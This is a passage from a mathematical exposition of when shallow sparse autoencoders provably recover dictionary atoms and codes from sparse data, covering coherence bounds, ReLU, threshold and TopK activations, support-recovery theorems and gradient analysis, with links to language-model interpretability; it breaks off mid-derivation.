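# When shallow autoencoders provably recover the features behind sparse data

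## What it means for an autoencoder to recover a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network with one hidden layer that learns to copy its input to its output while keeping all but a few of its hidden units at zero. Researchers use these networks to find features in language models. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of a thousand or more numbers, and a single coordinate of that vector rarely has a single meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to store than it has coordinates, so each concept gets a direction instead, and the vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the few concepts present. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window, where the vector must carry both concepts for the model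 to predict the word "burglary". A sparse autoencoder that works as hoped gives each concept its own hidden unit.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so we can't check an autoencoder's hidden units against one. Low reconstruction error is a poor substitute for that check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on vectors with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 random directions. Three kinds reproduced 67 to 73% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions. A fourth found nearly all of them in one of the two settings. A recovery guarantee is a theorem that gives conditions on the data, the network and the training under which the hidden units provably end up pointing along the true directions.

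### Data built from a few atoms

The theorems start from an assumption about where the data come from. There are n unknown directions, the atoms, each a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. (Interpretability papers call them ground-truth or monosemantic features.) Side by side, as columns A₁, …, Aₙ, they form a d × n matrix A, the dictionary. Each sample is

y = Ax = x₁A₁ + x₂A₂ + … + xₙAₙ,

where the code x lists how strongly each atom occurs. The observer sees only y, and has N samples of it. Most entries of x are zero; the positions of the rest are the support of x, and the sparsity k is the largest number of atoms that occur together in one sample. Some theorists add a little random noise to y, as Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, do. They also treat both signed codes and codes without negative entries. For language models Chen and colleagues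 assume nonnegative codes, on the ground that the opposite of a concept's direction would often stand for a different or even contradictory concept.

The atoms A₁ = (0, 1), A₂ = (0.87, −0.5) and A₃ = (−0.87, −0.5), which lie 120° apart in the plane, illustrate most of the ways recovery can succeed or fail. The code x = (0, 2, 0) gives y = (1.73, −1), a point on the ray through A₂. If every sample contained a single atom with a positive coefficient, the data would lie on three rays from the origin, and anyone could read the atoms off a plot.

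This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that n exceeds d. Overcomplete atoms cannot all be perpendicular, because d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular directions. The coherence μ measures how far they fall short: it is the largest absolute inner product |⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩| between two different atoms, and in the triangle it equals 1/2. (Nguyen and colleagues write the same quantity as μ/√d, and so do Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*; divide their μ by √d to get the one used here.) The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, includes a floor under the coherence, the Welch bound:

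μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three atoms in two dimensions the floor is exactly 1/2, so no three directions in a plane overlap less than these. For 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions it is 0.098. When n is much larger than d, the floor approaches 1/√d, so it falls as the dimension grows. At d = 4,096 it is about 0.016.

### The network and its activations

The autoencoder has M hidden units. Unit i has a weight vector Wᵢ with d entries and a bias bᵢ, a constant added to its input. It computes tᵢ = Wᵢᵀy + bᵢ, applies an activation function σ, and contributes σ(tᵢ) times a vector of its own to the output. With the weight vectors as the columns of a d × M matrix W, the whole network is

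z = σ(Wᵀy + b),  ŷ = Wz.

Here the encoder and the decoder share the matrix W, and the weights are tied. An untied autoencoder has a separate decoder matrix D, so that ŷ = Dz. Most of the theory concerns tied weights, in which one vector both detects an atom and writes it back. Training lowers the squared loss

L = ½ E‖y − ŷ‖²,

where E is the average over the data. Chen and colleagues also give each unit an output scale and subtract a common offset from the input, adding it back at the end; the proofs drop or fix both.

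The activation function decides which units stay silent. Four are in common use:

| Activation | Output for a unit with input t | What sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(t, 0) | the bias, since the cut-off itself is zero |
| Hard threshold | t if t > λ or t < −λ, otherwise 0 | a fixed number λ |
| JumpReLU | t if t > θ, otherwise 0 | a trained number θ for each unit |
| TopK | t if t is among the K largest of the M inputs, otherwise 0 | the other units' inputs on the same sample |

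The hard threshold suits signed codes because it keeps large negative values. With ReLU, a bias of −0.2 sets every unit whose weighted input is below 0.2 to zero, but it also subtracts 0.2 from the output of every other unit. The hard threshold and JumpReLU leave the surviving values unchanged. TopK fixes the number of active units at K, which the person training the network chooses, usually without knowing k, a property of the data.

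### Recovering atoms and recovering codes

Even with perfect data, a method can recover a dictionary only up to the order, scale and sign of its atoms. This is because y stays the same if we swap two atoms along with their coefficients, double an atom and halve its coefficient, or flip the signs of an atom and its coefficient. Fixing every atom at length 1 settles the scale, and requiring nonnegative codes settles the sign.

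Nguyen and colleagues measure recovery as a distance. A weight matrix is δ-close to the dictionary if, after some relabelling (and sign flips for signed codes), ‖Wᵢ − Aᵢ‖ ≤ δ for every atom i, so one badly missed atom violates the condition. For unit vectors, this distance is related to the cosine similarity that experimenters report by ⟨Wᵢ, Aᵢ⟩ = 1 − ½‖Wᵢ − Aᵢ‖². A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.995. In one synthetic test with 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues used a much looser standard, counting an atom as found at a cosine of 0.946, which corresponds to a distance of 0.33.

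When the network has more hidden units than there are atoms, it is natural to require that each atom have at least one unit close to it. Chen and colleagues also allow for feature splitting, in which no single learned direction points along an atom but a nonnegative combination of several does.

Everything above concerns the atoms, but *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines recovery by the codes. The hidden activations z must equal x, apart from reordering and extra zeros. The same network can meet one definition and fail the other. For example, if the weights exactly equal the atoms of the triangle and the activation is ReLU with zero bias, the atoms are recovered perfectly, and the codes are as follows.

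| True code x | Input to the three units, Aᵀy | Learned code z |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers the code exactly when one atom is present. For (1, 1, 0) it finds the right support but halves the values, and for (0.4, 0.2, 0) it loses the weaker atom. When two atoms are present, the network keeps the weaker one only if its coefficient is more than half the stronger one's. Cui and colleagues give the example (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), which the network turns into (0.3, 0, 0). Since the three atoms sum to zero, that code and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same y, so no encoder could tell them apart. Likewise, in the last row, a sample containing all three atoms equally is indistinguishable from an empty one.

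Recovering the codes is a stronger result than recovering the atoms. Given correct codes for enough varied samples, least squares returns the atoms as A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ whenever the inverse exists, where the columns of Y are the samples and the columns of X are their codes. Correct atoms do not guarantee correct codes, as the table shows. Support recovery, where the active units are exactly those matching the atoms present, lies between the two, and most proofs use it as an intermediate step. The claim that sparse autoencoders "fail to recover" features is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these they fail to recover. In a language model, the atoms represent the concepts that exist, and the codes measure how strongly each concept is present in a given sentence.

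### Four questions a guarantee may answer

No training method can recover the atoms unless the data determine them. In the triangle example, once two atoms can occur together with arbitrary positive strengths, the samples fill the whole plane. Any three directions that do not all fit in one half-plane can then explain every sample, using at most two directions per sample. Only the relative frequency of different points could still identify the true atoms.

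Even when the dictionary is known, the code may be ambiguous. The classical test, described in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms. If the spark exceeds 2k, every k-sparse code is unique. The triangle has spark 3, which exceeds 2k for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Since A₁ + A₂ = −A₃, the signed codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same point. Nonnegative codes with at most two atoms are still unique, so the test is sufficient but not necessary. For an unknown dictionary, Chen and colleagues prove that the atoms are determined up to a small error and splitting when samples contain few atoms, any given pair of atoms rarely occurs together, and the coherence is small. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries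 that sparse autoencoders learn allow unique codes.

The encoder solves for a sparse code crudely, with a matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that such an encoder may not be expressive enough to reach the usual solutions of the sparse coding problem, even when the dictionary is known. However, Rangamani et al. and Nguyen et al. prove that it can find the right support with high probability if its weights are already close to the atoms and the cut-off is set correctly.

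The loss can favour the true dictionary in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the gradient nearly vanishes there, which Rangamani and colleagues prove. Such a point could still be a saddle, or a local minimum with a lower one elsewhere. In the strong sense, the true dictionary has the lowest loss of all, which Cui and colleagues prove in the limit where samples almost never contain more than one atom. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) instead derives constraints on optimal dictionaries without assuming that the data are sparse sums.

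**Convergence of gradient descent.** A minimum is useful only if training reaches it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a small neighbourhood of the dictionary from a warm start, meaning an initial weight matrix that is already δ-close. Chen and colleagues start from random weights, but their result requires hidden units that train independently of one another, many more of them than there are atoms, and atoms drawn at random.

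| | Data determine the atoms | Encoder finds the support | Loss favours the dictionary | Descent gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rangamani and colleagues | – | yes, near the atoms | gradient nearly zero near it | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | – | yes, near the atoms | – | yes, from a warm start |
| Cui and colleagues | – | – | yes, at extreme sparsity | – |
| Chen and colleagues | yes, up to splitting | – | – | yes, from a random start |

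The results in these rows do not together form a complete proof because their assumptions differ. For instance, Cui and colleagues need atoms whose inner products are never positive, whereas Chen and colleagues use random atoms, whose inner products have both signs.

### The orthonormal case, and why it does not extend

The true dictionary is a global minimum of the squared loss in one simple setting, which Rangamani and colleagues mention before turning to the harder one. Suppose n = d, the atoms are orthonormal (AᵀA = I), and the codes are nonnegative, whether or not they are sparse. If the autoencoder has n hidden ReLU units, zero bias and weights W = A, the encoder computes AᵀAx = x, ReLU leaves x unchanged because no entry is negative, and the decoder returns Ax = y. The loss is therefore zero on every sample, which is the lowest value a squared loss can take.

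If each atom sometimes occurs alone, A is also the only orthonormal weight matrix with zero loss, up to the order of its columns. Zero loss on the sample Aᵢ requires W ReLU(WᵀAᵢ) = Aᵢ. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives ReLU(WᵀAᵢ) = WᵀAᵢ, so WᵀA has no negative entries. It is also orthogonal, because it is a product of two orthogonal matrices. Perpendicular columns without negative entries cannot both be nonzero in the same row, so WᵀA is a permutation matrix and W is A with its columns reordered. This result depends on the ReLU. With the identity as activation, ŷ = WWᵀy = y for every orthonormal W, so the loss is always zero and carries no information about the atoms.

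With more atoms than dimensions the argument breaks at its first step. AᵀA is now an n × n matrix of rank at most d and cannot be the identity. A hidden unit whose weight vector is Aᵢ, with zero bias, receives

xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩xⱼ.

The sum is the interference, the part of the input that comes from other atoms. In the triangle, with one atom present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the loss is still zero. But once n exceeds 2d, some two atoms must have a positive inner product, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. When one of those two atoms occurs alone, the other's unit receives a positive input and adds a stray vector to the output. Several such vectors cannot cancel, because each has a positive component along the atom that is present.

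More atoms per sample can make the interference worse. If the coefficients are at most 1, it can reach (k − 1)μ, which is 0.9 for k = 10 and μ = 0.1, almost as large as the signal from an atom that is present. A negative bias can silence the stray units, but it also shrinks the activations of the others. Suppose one atom is present with strength x, and a bias of −β, with β smaller than x, keeps every other unit at zero. The output is then (x − β) times the atom, and the loss is β²/2 instead of zero. Because the loss at W = A is above zero, the orthonormal argument does not rule out another weight matrix with a lower loss.

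## Choosing an activation and a bias that pick out the right atoms

A bias strong enough to silence the stray units may also silence units whose atoms are present. Whether some bias silences only the stray units depends on how large the interference can get.

### Signal against interference

Suppose every weight vector has length 1 and lies within δ of its atom, and every nonzero coefficient is positive and lies between a₁ and a₂. A unit with bias −β receives

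tᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, Aᵢ⟩xᵢ + Zᵢ − β, where Zᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨Wᵢ, Aⱼ⟩xⱼ.

The first term, the signal, is at least (1 − δ²/2)xᵢ, by the relation between distance and cosine similarity. The second, Zᵢ, is the interference. Each of its weights splits into two parts,

⟨Wᵢ, Aⱼ⟩ = ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩ + ⟨Wᵢ − Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩,

of which the first is at most μ in absolute value and the second at most δ. So even perfectly learned weights leave interference of order μ, and imperfect weights add to it.

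Let I be the largest absolute interference that any sample can cause. If atom i is absent, its unit receives at most I − β, and if it is present, the unit receives at least (1 − δ²/2)a₁ − I − β. The layer therefore finds the right support on every sample if

I ≤ β < (1 − δ²/2)a₁ − I.

Such a β exists when the interference stays below half of the weakest signal. The simplest bound takes each of the k interference terms at its largest, which gives I ≤ k(μ + δ)a₂. With perfect weights, 25 atoms per sample and all coefficients equal to 1, this bound guarantees a suitable β only if μ is below 0.02. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, so random atoms would need d to be at least about 2,500. The theorems below differ mainly in how they bound I.

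### A ReLU layer with a threshold of twice the mean

Rangamani and colleagues set β = 2mk(δ + μ), where m is the mean of a nonzero coefficient. Their codes are nonnegative, and the coefficients are independent once the support is fixed.

Take an absent atom first. Because no coefficient is negative, Zᵢ is at most (δ + μ) times the sum of the active coefficients. That sum averages at most km, so the unit fires wrongly only if the sum exceeds twice its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent variables strays from its mean, puts the probability of this at no more than

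exp(−2km²/(a₂ − a₁)²).

The factor δ + μ cancels, so the failure probability depends only on the coefficients and k. This bound is for one unit, and extending it to all n units multiplies it by n, so k must grow faster than log n if the coefficients' distribution stays fixed.

If atom i is present, the worst interference is −a₂k(δ + μ), and the unit still fires if

a₁ > (a₂ + 2m)k(δ + μ)/(1 − δ).

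Rangamani and colleagues write the quantities in these conditions as powers of n, with k = nᵖ, μ = n^(−ξ) and δ of order n^(−p−ν²), where ν is a positive constant and p + ν² < ξ. Then k(δ + μ) tends to zero as the dictionary grows. The weakest coefficient may shrink relative to the strongest, as long as a₁ is at least of order a₂n^(−ν²).

The probability in this theorem matters only when some coefficients exceed 2m. Otherwise the sum cannot reach twice its mean, and the threshold already exceeds the worst possible interference. No coefficient exceeds 2m under a uniform distribution on positive numbers, such as the range from 1 to 10 that Rangamani and colleagues use in their simulations. For such codes, a threshold of a₂k(δ + μ) would suffice and leave a larger margin for the signal.

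### Three cases of code consistency

Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call code consistency, for warm starts with δ of order 1/log d. They also allow Gaussian noise with standard deviation of order 1/√d in each coordinate. Such a noise vector is about as long as an atom, but only its component along a unit's weight vector affects that unit. With high probability, that component is at most log d/√d for every unit, or 0.13 at d = 4,096.

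| Code | Activation | Coherence | Atoms per sample | Cut-off | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Hard threshold | μ ≤ 1/log² d | k ≤ d/log d | λ = a₁/2, no bias | Support and signs |
| Nonnegative | ReLU | μ ≤ δ/k | k = O(1/δ²) | bias between −(1 − δ)a₁ + a₂δ√k and −a₂δ√k | Support |
| Nonnegative | Hard threshold | μ ≤ δ/k | k = O(1/δ²) | λ = a₁/2, no bias | Support |

In the two nonnegative cases the improvement over Rangamani and colleagues comes from bounding the interference as a whole. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |Zᵢ| is at most the length of the code times the root of the sum of ⟨Wᵢ, Aⱼ⟩² over the active atoms. The length of the code is at most a₂√k. For the other factor, the error Wᵢ − Aᵢ is a single vector of length δ, and it cannot point along k nearly perpendicular atoms at once. Its squared inner products with all of them add up to about δ² at most, where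 the simple bound would allow kδ². The result is

|Zᵢ| ≤ a₂√(k²μ² + kδ²), up to a constant factor.

Because μ ≤ δ/k, the first term is negligible and only a₂δ√k remains. Substituting this into the central inequality gives the bias window in the table. The window is nonempty only if a₂δ√k is well below a₁, so k can be at most a small multiple of 1/δ².

The factor of √k can't be improved without further assumptions. If the active atoms are perpendicular and Wᵢ has the same positive inner product with all k of them, each contributes δ/√k, and with coefficients of 1 the total is δ√k.

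### An example with 25 atoms

If every nonzero coefficient equals 1 and each sample contains 25 atoms, Nguyen and colleagues' window for the bias runs from −(1 − δ) + 5δ to −5δ. This window is nonempty only if δ ≤ 1/11, which requires a cosine similarity of at least about 0.996 between each weight vector and its atom.

At δ = 0.05, the window is [−0.70, −0.25] and the coherence must be at most 0.05/25 = 0.002. Typical inner products between random atoms are below 0.002 only if d exceeds 250,000, and the coherence is the largest inner product, which for 10,000 random atoms is more than five times the typical one. Even with the best possible arrangement of atoms, the Welch bound implies that a dictionary with n = 2d cannot reach 0.002 until d is about 125,000. At d = 4,096, a size common in language models, the lower bound for large dictionaries is 0.016, eight times the allowed coherence.

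Part of this requirement comes from the proof. The window ignores smaller terms. With them included, the interference can reach kμ + δ√k‖A_S‖, where A_S is the matrix of the 25 active atoms and ‖A_S‖ is the most it can stretch a vector (here at most 1.024). This raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.31 and narrows the window slightly, to about [−0.69, −0.31]. The same calculation shows that μ need not be as small as δ/k. At δ = 0.05, a suitable bias exists for coherence up to about 0.009, which typical random atoms reach at about 12,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore requires about twenty times as many dimensions as the proof method needs, though 4,096 are still too few.

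The threshold of Rangamani and colleagues fails on the same example. With δ = 0.05 and μ = 0.002 it is

β = 2 × 25 × 0.052 = 2.6.

A unit whose atom is present receives at most 1 + 24 × 0.052 = 2.25 before the bias, which is too little to overcome the bias, so every unit stays inactive on every sample. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition on a₁ does not hold here. The condition becomes 1 > 75(δ + 0.002)/(1 − δ), which requires δ below about 0.011. Even with exactly perpendicular atoms, δ must be below 1/76, or about 0.013.

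In their simulations, Rangamani and colleagues replaced the factor 2 with 0.3, chosen so that the layer recovered a large fraction of the support. In the example this gives β = 0.39, well inside the window above. The proof does not cover that choice, since 0.3 times the bound on the mean interference is below the bound itself. The smaller factor also did not always work. With 256 atoms and about five per sample, they suspected that every hidden unit output zero at the true dictionary. The gradient is then zero, so training cannot fix the problem.

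All these cut-offs depend on quantities that nobody knows for a language model, such as a₁, k and δ. So a trainer has to set the bias some other way, for instance by adjusting it until each unit fires on a chosen fraction of samples.

### Why signed codes allow more atoms

With signed codes, the limit rises from 1/δ² to d/log d because contributions of opposite sign cancel. The assumptions come from *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015), which analyzes methods that alternate between estimating the codes and updating the dictionary. Given the support, the nonzero coefficients have mean zero and variance 1, are pairwise independent, and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are about as rare as for a Gaussian. Nguyen and colleagues assume full independence, not just pairwise.

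Fix the support S. The interference then has mean zero, and its variance is the sum of ⟨Wᵢ, Aⱼ⟩² over the atoms in S other than i. Over all n atoms the sum is

‖AᵀWᵢ‖² ≤ ‖A‖² = O(n/d).

Here ‖A‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the dictionary stretches any vector. Both papers assume it is of order √(n/d), as it is for random atoms. Since each atom belongs to a random support with probability of order k/n, the average variance is of order

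(k/n) × (n/d) = k/d.

The bounds on μ and δ keep any single term from dominating the sum, so the variance stays near this average on almost every support. Among n sub-Gaussian variables with variance k/d, the largest is of order √(k log n/d). This is below a₁/2 if k is at most a small multiple of d/log n. Since n is at most a constant times d, log n and log d are interchangeable.

When each sample combines 25 of 8,192 random atoms with coefficients of +1 or −1, and d = 4,096, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The largest interference across all 8,192 units on a sample is then about 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. The nonnegative theorem needs a far larger d for the same number of atoms.

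Nguyen and colleagues refer to Arora and colleagues for this case instead of proving it. The variance bound in Nguyen et al.'s appendix, of order kμ² + δ², is too weak to prove it. With μ = 1/log² d and k = d/log d, the bound grows with d, so the proof has to average over supports as above. Arora and colleagues assume a much stricter limit on k, at most a small multiple of 1/(μ log d). At d = 4,096 and μ = 1/√d, that is about 8 atoms, compared with 492 for d/log d, ignoring constants in both.

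Nonnegative coefficients have a positive mean, so their contributions don't cancel in the same way. A weight vector that is partly aligned with the average of the data picks up a little extra from nearly every active atom. But the bound δ√k is for the worst support, where the atoms present are exactly those that Wᵢ is partly aligned with. If supports are random, the mean interference is m(k/n) times the sum of ⟨Wᵢ, Aⱼ⟩ over the whole dictionary, and the spectral norm limits it to order mk/√d. This suggests that the true limit on k is of order √d and does not involve δ. Nguyen and colleagues call k = O(1/δ²) rather restrictive and a possible limitation of their analysis. In a language model, though, concepts do not occur in random combinations, and a weight vector may well be partly aligned with atoms that often occur with its own.

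### TopK needs no bias

An older result covers TopK. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with this activation on images and asked when the selected units would be the right ones. They assume that the weights equal the atoms and that K = k. Order the coefficients of a sample from the largest, x₁, to the smallest, xₖ, all positive. A unit whose atom is present receives at least xₖ − kμx₁, and a unit whose atom is absent receives at most kμx₁. The k largest inputs therefore belong to the right atoms if

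kμ ≤ xₖ/(2x₁).

TopK relies on the same central inequality, but each sample sets its own threshold. With a fixed bias, the weakest signal in any sample must exceed the strongest interference in any other. Suppose some samples have all coefficients equal to 1 and others have all equal to 10. A fixed bias must then block interference of up to 10kμ but pass a signal of 1. TopK only compares inputs within a sample, so the scale of the sample doesn't matter. However, K has to match k. If K = 25 and a sample contains 10 atoms, the other 15 places go to units that respond only to interference.

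Makhzani and Frey then argued that a trained network must have an incoherent dictionary, since its encoder finds the support. This does not follow from the theorem, which shows that incoherence is sufficient for finding the support but does not show that it is necessary. The triangle dictionary is a counterexample. With two atoms present, kμ = 1, which is at least twice what the theorem permits. But the inputs are x₁ − x₂/2, x₂ − x₁/2 and −(x₁ + x₂)/2, and the last is always the smallest when the coefficients are positive, so TopK with K = 2 finds the right pair.

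TopK can select the right atoms and still give them the wrong values. For the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), it selects the first two units, but their inputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. Makhzani and Frey described their encoder as the first half-step of a classical algorithm, iterative thresholding with inversion. The full algorithm selects k atoms, fits their coefficients by least squares, uses the remaining error to revise the selection, and repeats. In the triangle example, least squares on the first two atoms returns 0.4 and 0.2 exactly.

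### What the bias does to the values

In the example with 25 atoms, a ReLU bias β in the window [−0.70, −0.25] shrinks each coefficient by 25% to 70%. Because the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the reconstruction then misses about a fraction β² of the squared length of y, which is 6% at β = −0.25 and 49% at β = −0.70.

The bias subtracts the same amount from each coefficient, so at β = 0.4, coefficients of 1 and 2 come out as 0.6 and 1.6. A decoder with longer columns could correct this if every coefficient were 1, but not when coefficients differ, because no common factor restores both values.

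Nguyen and colleagues identify this error as the obstacle to proving that a ReLU autoencoder learns. They found no constant bias that both preserves the support and lets their convergence proof work, so they reduce the bias step by step as the weights improve. The hard threshold avoids the problem because it subtracts nothing. They prove that, for nonnegative codes, a unit's input exceeds a₁/2 if its atom is present and is below a₁/4 otherwise, so a threshold at a₁/2 separates the two cases. The conditions on μ and k are the same as for ReLU, so the hard threshold improves the values but does not make the support easier to find.

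Practitioners know shrinkage mostly from the L1 penalty used to train many sparse autoencoders, which adds the sum of the activations to the loss and so pushes every activation to be smaller. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) lists gated sparse autoencoders, JumpReLU and TopK as common remedies. Gated sparse autoencoders use separate computations to determine whether a unit fires and how strongly. All three remedies also help against the shrinkage caused by a bias.

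### The limit of a single pass

Even with the right support and no shrinkage, interference remains in the code's values, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that no choice of weights removes it. They study the amortisation gap, the difference between the best code a fixed encoder can produce and the code an unrestricted solver would find for the same sample. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal code for every input.

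The proof compares ranks. Let E be any encoder matrix, tied to the decoder or not, and let T = EA, so unit i receives Σⱼ Tᵢⱼxⱼ plus its bias. Suppose the layer exactly recovers every nonnegative code with at most two atoms.

1. If Tᵢⱼ were nonzero for some j ≠ i, we could change xᵢ slightly and adjust xⱼ so that unit i received the same input as before. It would then give the same output for two different values of xᵢ, and one of them would be wrong. So T is zero off the diagonal.
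2. No diagonal entry of T is zero, since otherwise that unit would never respond to its own atom. So T has rank n.
3. But T = EA passes through d dimensions, and its rank is at most d, which is less than n.

O'Neill and colleagues give the argument for ReLU, but the version here holds for any activation that acts on each unit separately. It also extends to TopK, because a surviving output equals its input, and that input can match xᵢ for all values of xⱼ only if Tᵢⱼ is zero. In the triangle example, every off-diagonal entry of T is −1/2, which is why the code (1, 1, 0) came back as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

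This is consistent with the support-recovery theorems, as O'Neill and colleagues explain in an appendix. Their proof concerns exact values for every sparse code, whereas the theorems of Rangamani and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues concern only the support, for most random codes. An encoder that meets the conditions of those theorems finds the support, which is the hard part, since least squares on the selected atoms then gives the exact coefficients when there is no noise and the weights equal the atoms.

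*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that recovering codes takes more dimensions with a linear map alone than when any method is allowed. For a million atoms with k = 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, if the unknown constants in both formulas equal 1. The typical width of 4,096 lies between them. The linear requirement grows roughly as k², and so does the requirement from the central inequality. With μ = 1/√d, the condition kμ < 1/2 means d > 4k², or 40,000 for k = 100.

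How much the gap matters in practice is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues tested it on small synthetic problems with 16 atoms, 8 dimensions and 3 atoms per sample. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one on the correlation between true and estimated codes, and optimising the standard encoder's codes further for each sample did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each code iteratively, beat the autoencoders by over 10%. The tests did not include TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

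Barin-Pacela and colleagues later tested whether the encoder or the dictionary caused poor recovery. They used FISTA, an iterative solver that computes a sparse code for each sample from a given dictionary. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true codes at every dictionary size they tried, from 50 atoms to 10,000. They then took a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary and replaced only the encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, because the learned directions were substantially wrong. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck.

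Their swap came after training, so it cannot rule out that the crude encoder had already made the dictionary learn the wrong directions. One of their experiments suggests that it did. With 100 atoms, 47 dimensions and 10 atoms per sample, a method that used FISTA during dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training samples, while the sparse autoencoders did not catch up however much data they received. At 5,000 atoms the FISTA-based method also failed. Its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, so a better encoder alone does not solve the problem at scale.

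## Checking that the loss is nearly flat at the true dictionary

The support theorems all assume that the weights are already close to the atoms. Training keeps them there only if the gradient of the loss is small at the dictionary. In the orthonormal case the gradient is exactly zero, but with an overcomplete dictionary and a negative bias, calculating it takes some work. Rangamani and colleagues calculated it for the ordinary squared loss and proved that it is nearly zero in a small ball around the dictionary.

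### The theorem and its yardstick

The setting is that of their support theorem, with tied ReLU units, nonnegative codes, weight vectors within δ of their atoms and a bias of −β, where β = 2mk(δ + μ). In addition, every atom is equally likely to occur, and so is every pair of atoms. The mean square of a nonzero coefficient is m₂. Rangamani and colleagues let the dictionary grow, with k = nᵖ, and state their conditions as inequalities between exponents, which amount to

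k²δ → 0,  k²μ → 0,  k²/n → 0.

They also need a₁ to be not too small relative to a₂, and exp(km²/2(a₂ − a₁)²) to grow faster than any power of n. Both hold if the distribution of the coefficients stays fixed. Then, for every hidden unit i,

‖E[∂L/∂Wᵢ]‖ = o(m₂k/n),

meaning that the left side divided by m₂k/n tends to zero.

The factor k/n is the fraction of samples that contain a given atom, and the atom's unit fires only on those samples. The unit's gradient is zero on all the others, so at fixed k its average gradient shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, even if its weights are badly wrong. For example, a weight vector of length 1 whose cosine similarity to its atom is only 0.8 has an average gradient of about 0.48m₂k/n when the atom occurs alone and the bias is zero. A bound on the gradient is therefore informative only if it is small compared with k/n, as this one is.

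Here k²μ has to be small, which is much stricter than the condition for finding the support, where k(δ + μ) had to be small. A large dictionary in d dimensions has a coherence μ of at least about 1/√d, so d must be well above k⁴. With 25 atoms per sample, d must be well above 390,000. At d = 4,096, k must be well below 8.

### Why the gradient nearly vanishes

Write r = ŷ − y for the reconstruction error. With tied weights, Wᵢ affects the output in two ways, as a decoder column and as an encoder row, and the gradient has a term for each:

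∂L/∂Wᵢ = 1[tᵢ > 0] · (tᵢ r + ⟨Wᵢ, r⟩ y).

The indicator 1[tᵢ > 0] equals 1 when the unit fires and 0 otherwise. Similar indicators for the other units appear in r, and they make the expectation hard to calculate because each depends on the weights and the whole sample.

Rangamani and colleagues replace every indicator by a simpler one, which equals 1 exactly when the unit's atom is in the support. The two differ only when support recovery fails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the replacement changes the expected gradient by at most

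(root mean square difference of the two gradients) × √(probability of a failure).

The first factor grows at most like a power of n, and the second shrinks faster than any power, so the product is negligible for large n. For moderate k the bound may still be loose. With coefficients uniform between 1 and 10, the support theorem bounds the probability of a false activation by 8 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 25, but only by 0.22 for k = 2. This step therefore favours large k, while the conditions on k² favour small k. (For this particular distribution, as noted earlier, false activations cannot happen at all.)

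After the replacement, the gradient is a polynomial in the coefficients. Its expectation depends only on m, m₂, the bias, the inner products between weights and atoms, and the frequencies with which one, two or three given atoms occur together. Those frequencies are about k/n, (k/n)² and (k/n)³. Collecting the terms along Wᵢ and along Aᵢ gives

αᵢWᵢ − γᵢAᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ contains everything else.

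The case of a single atom shows why the first two terms cancel. Let the sample be xAᵢ, ignore the bias, and write c = ⟨Wᵢ, Aᵢ⟩ and ℓ = ‖Wᵢ‖. The unit outputs cx, the error is r = x(cWᵢ − Aᵢ), and the gradient is

x²[c²Wᵢ − c(2 − ℓ²)Aᵢ].

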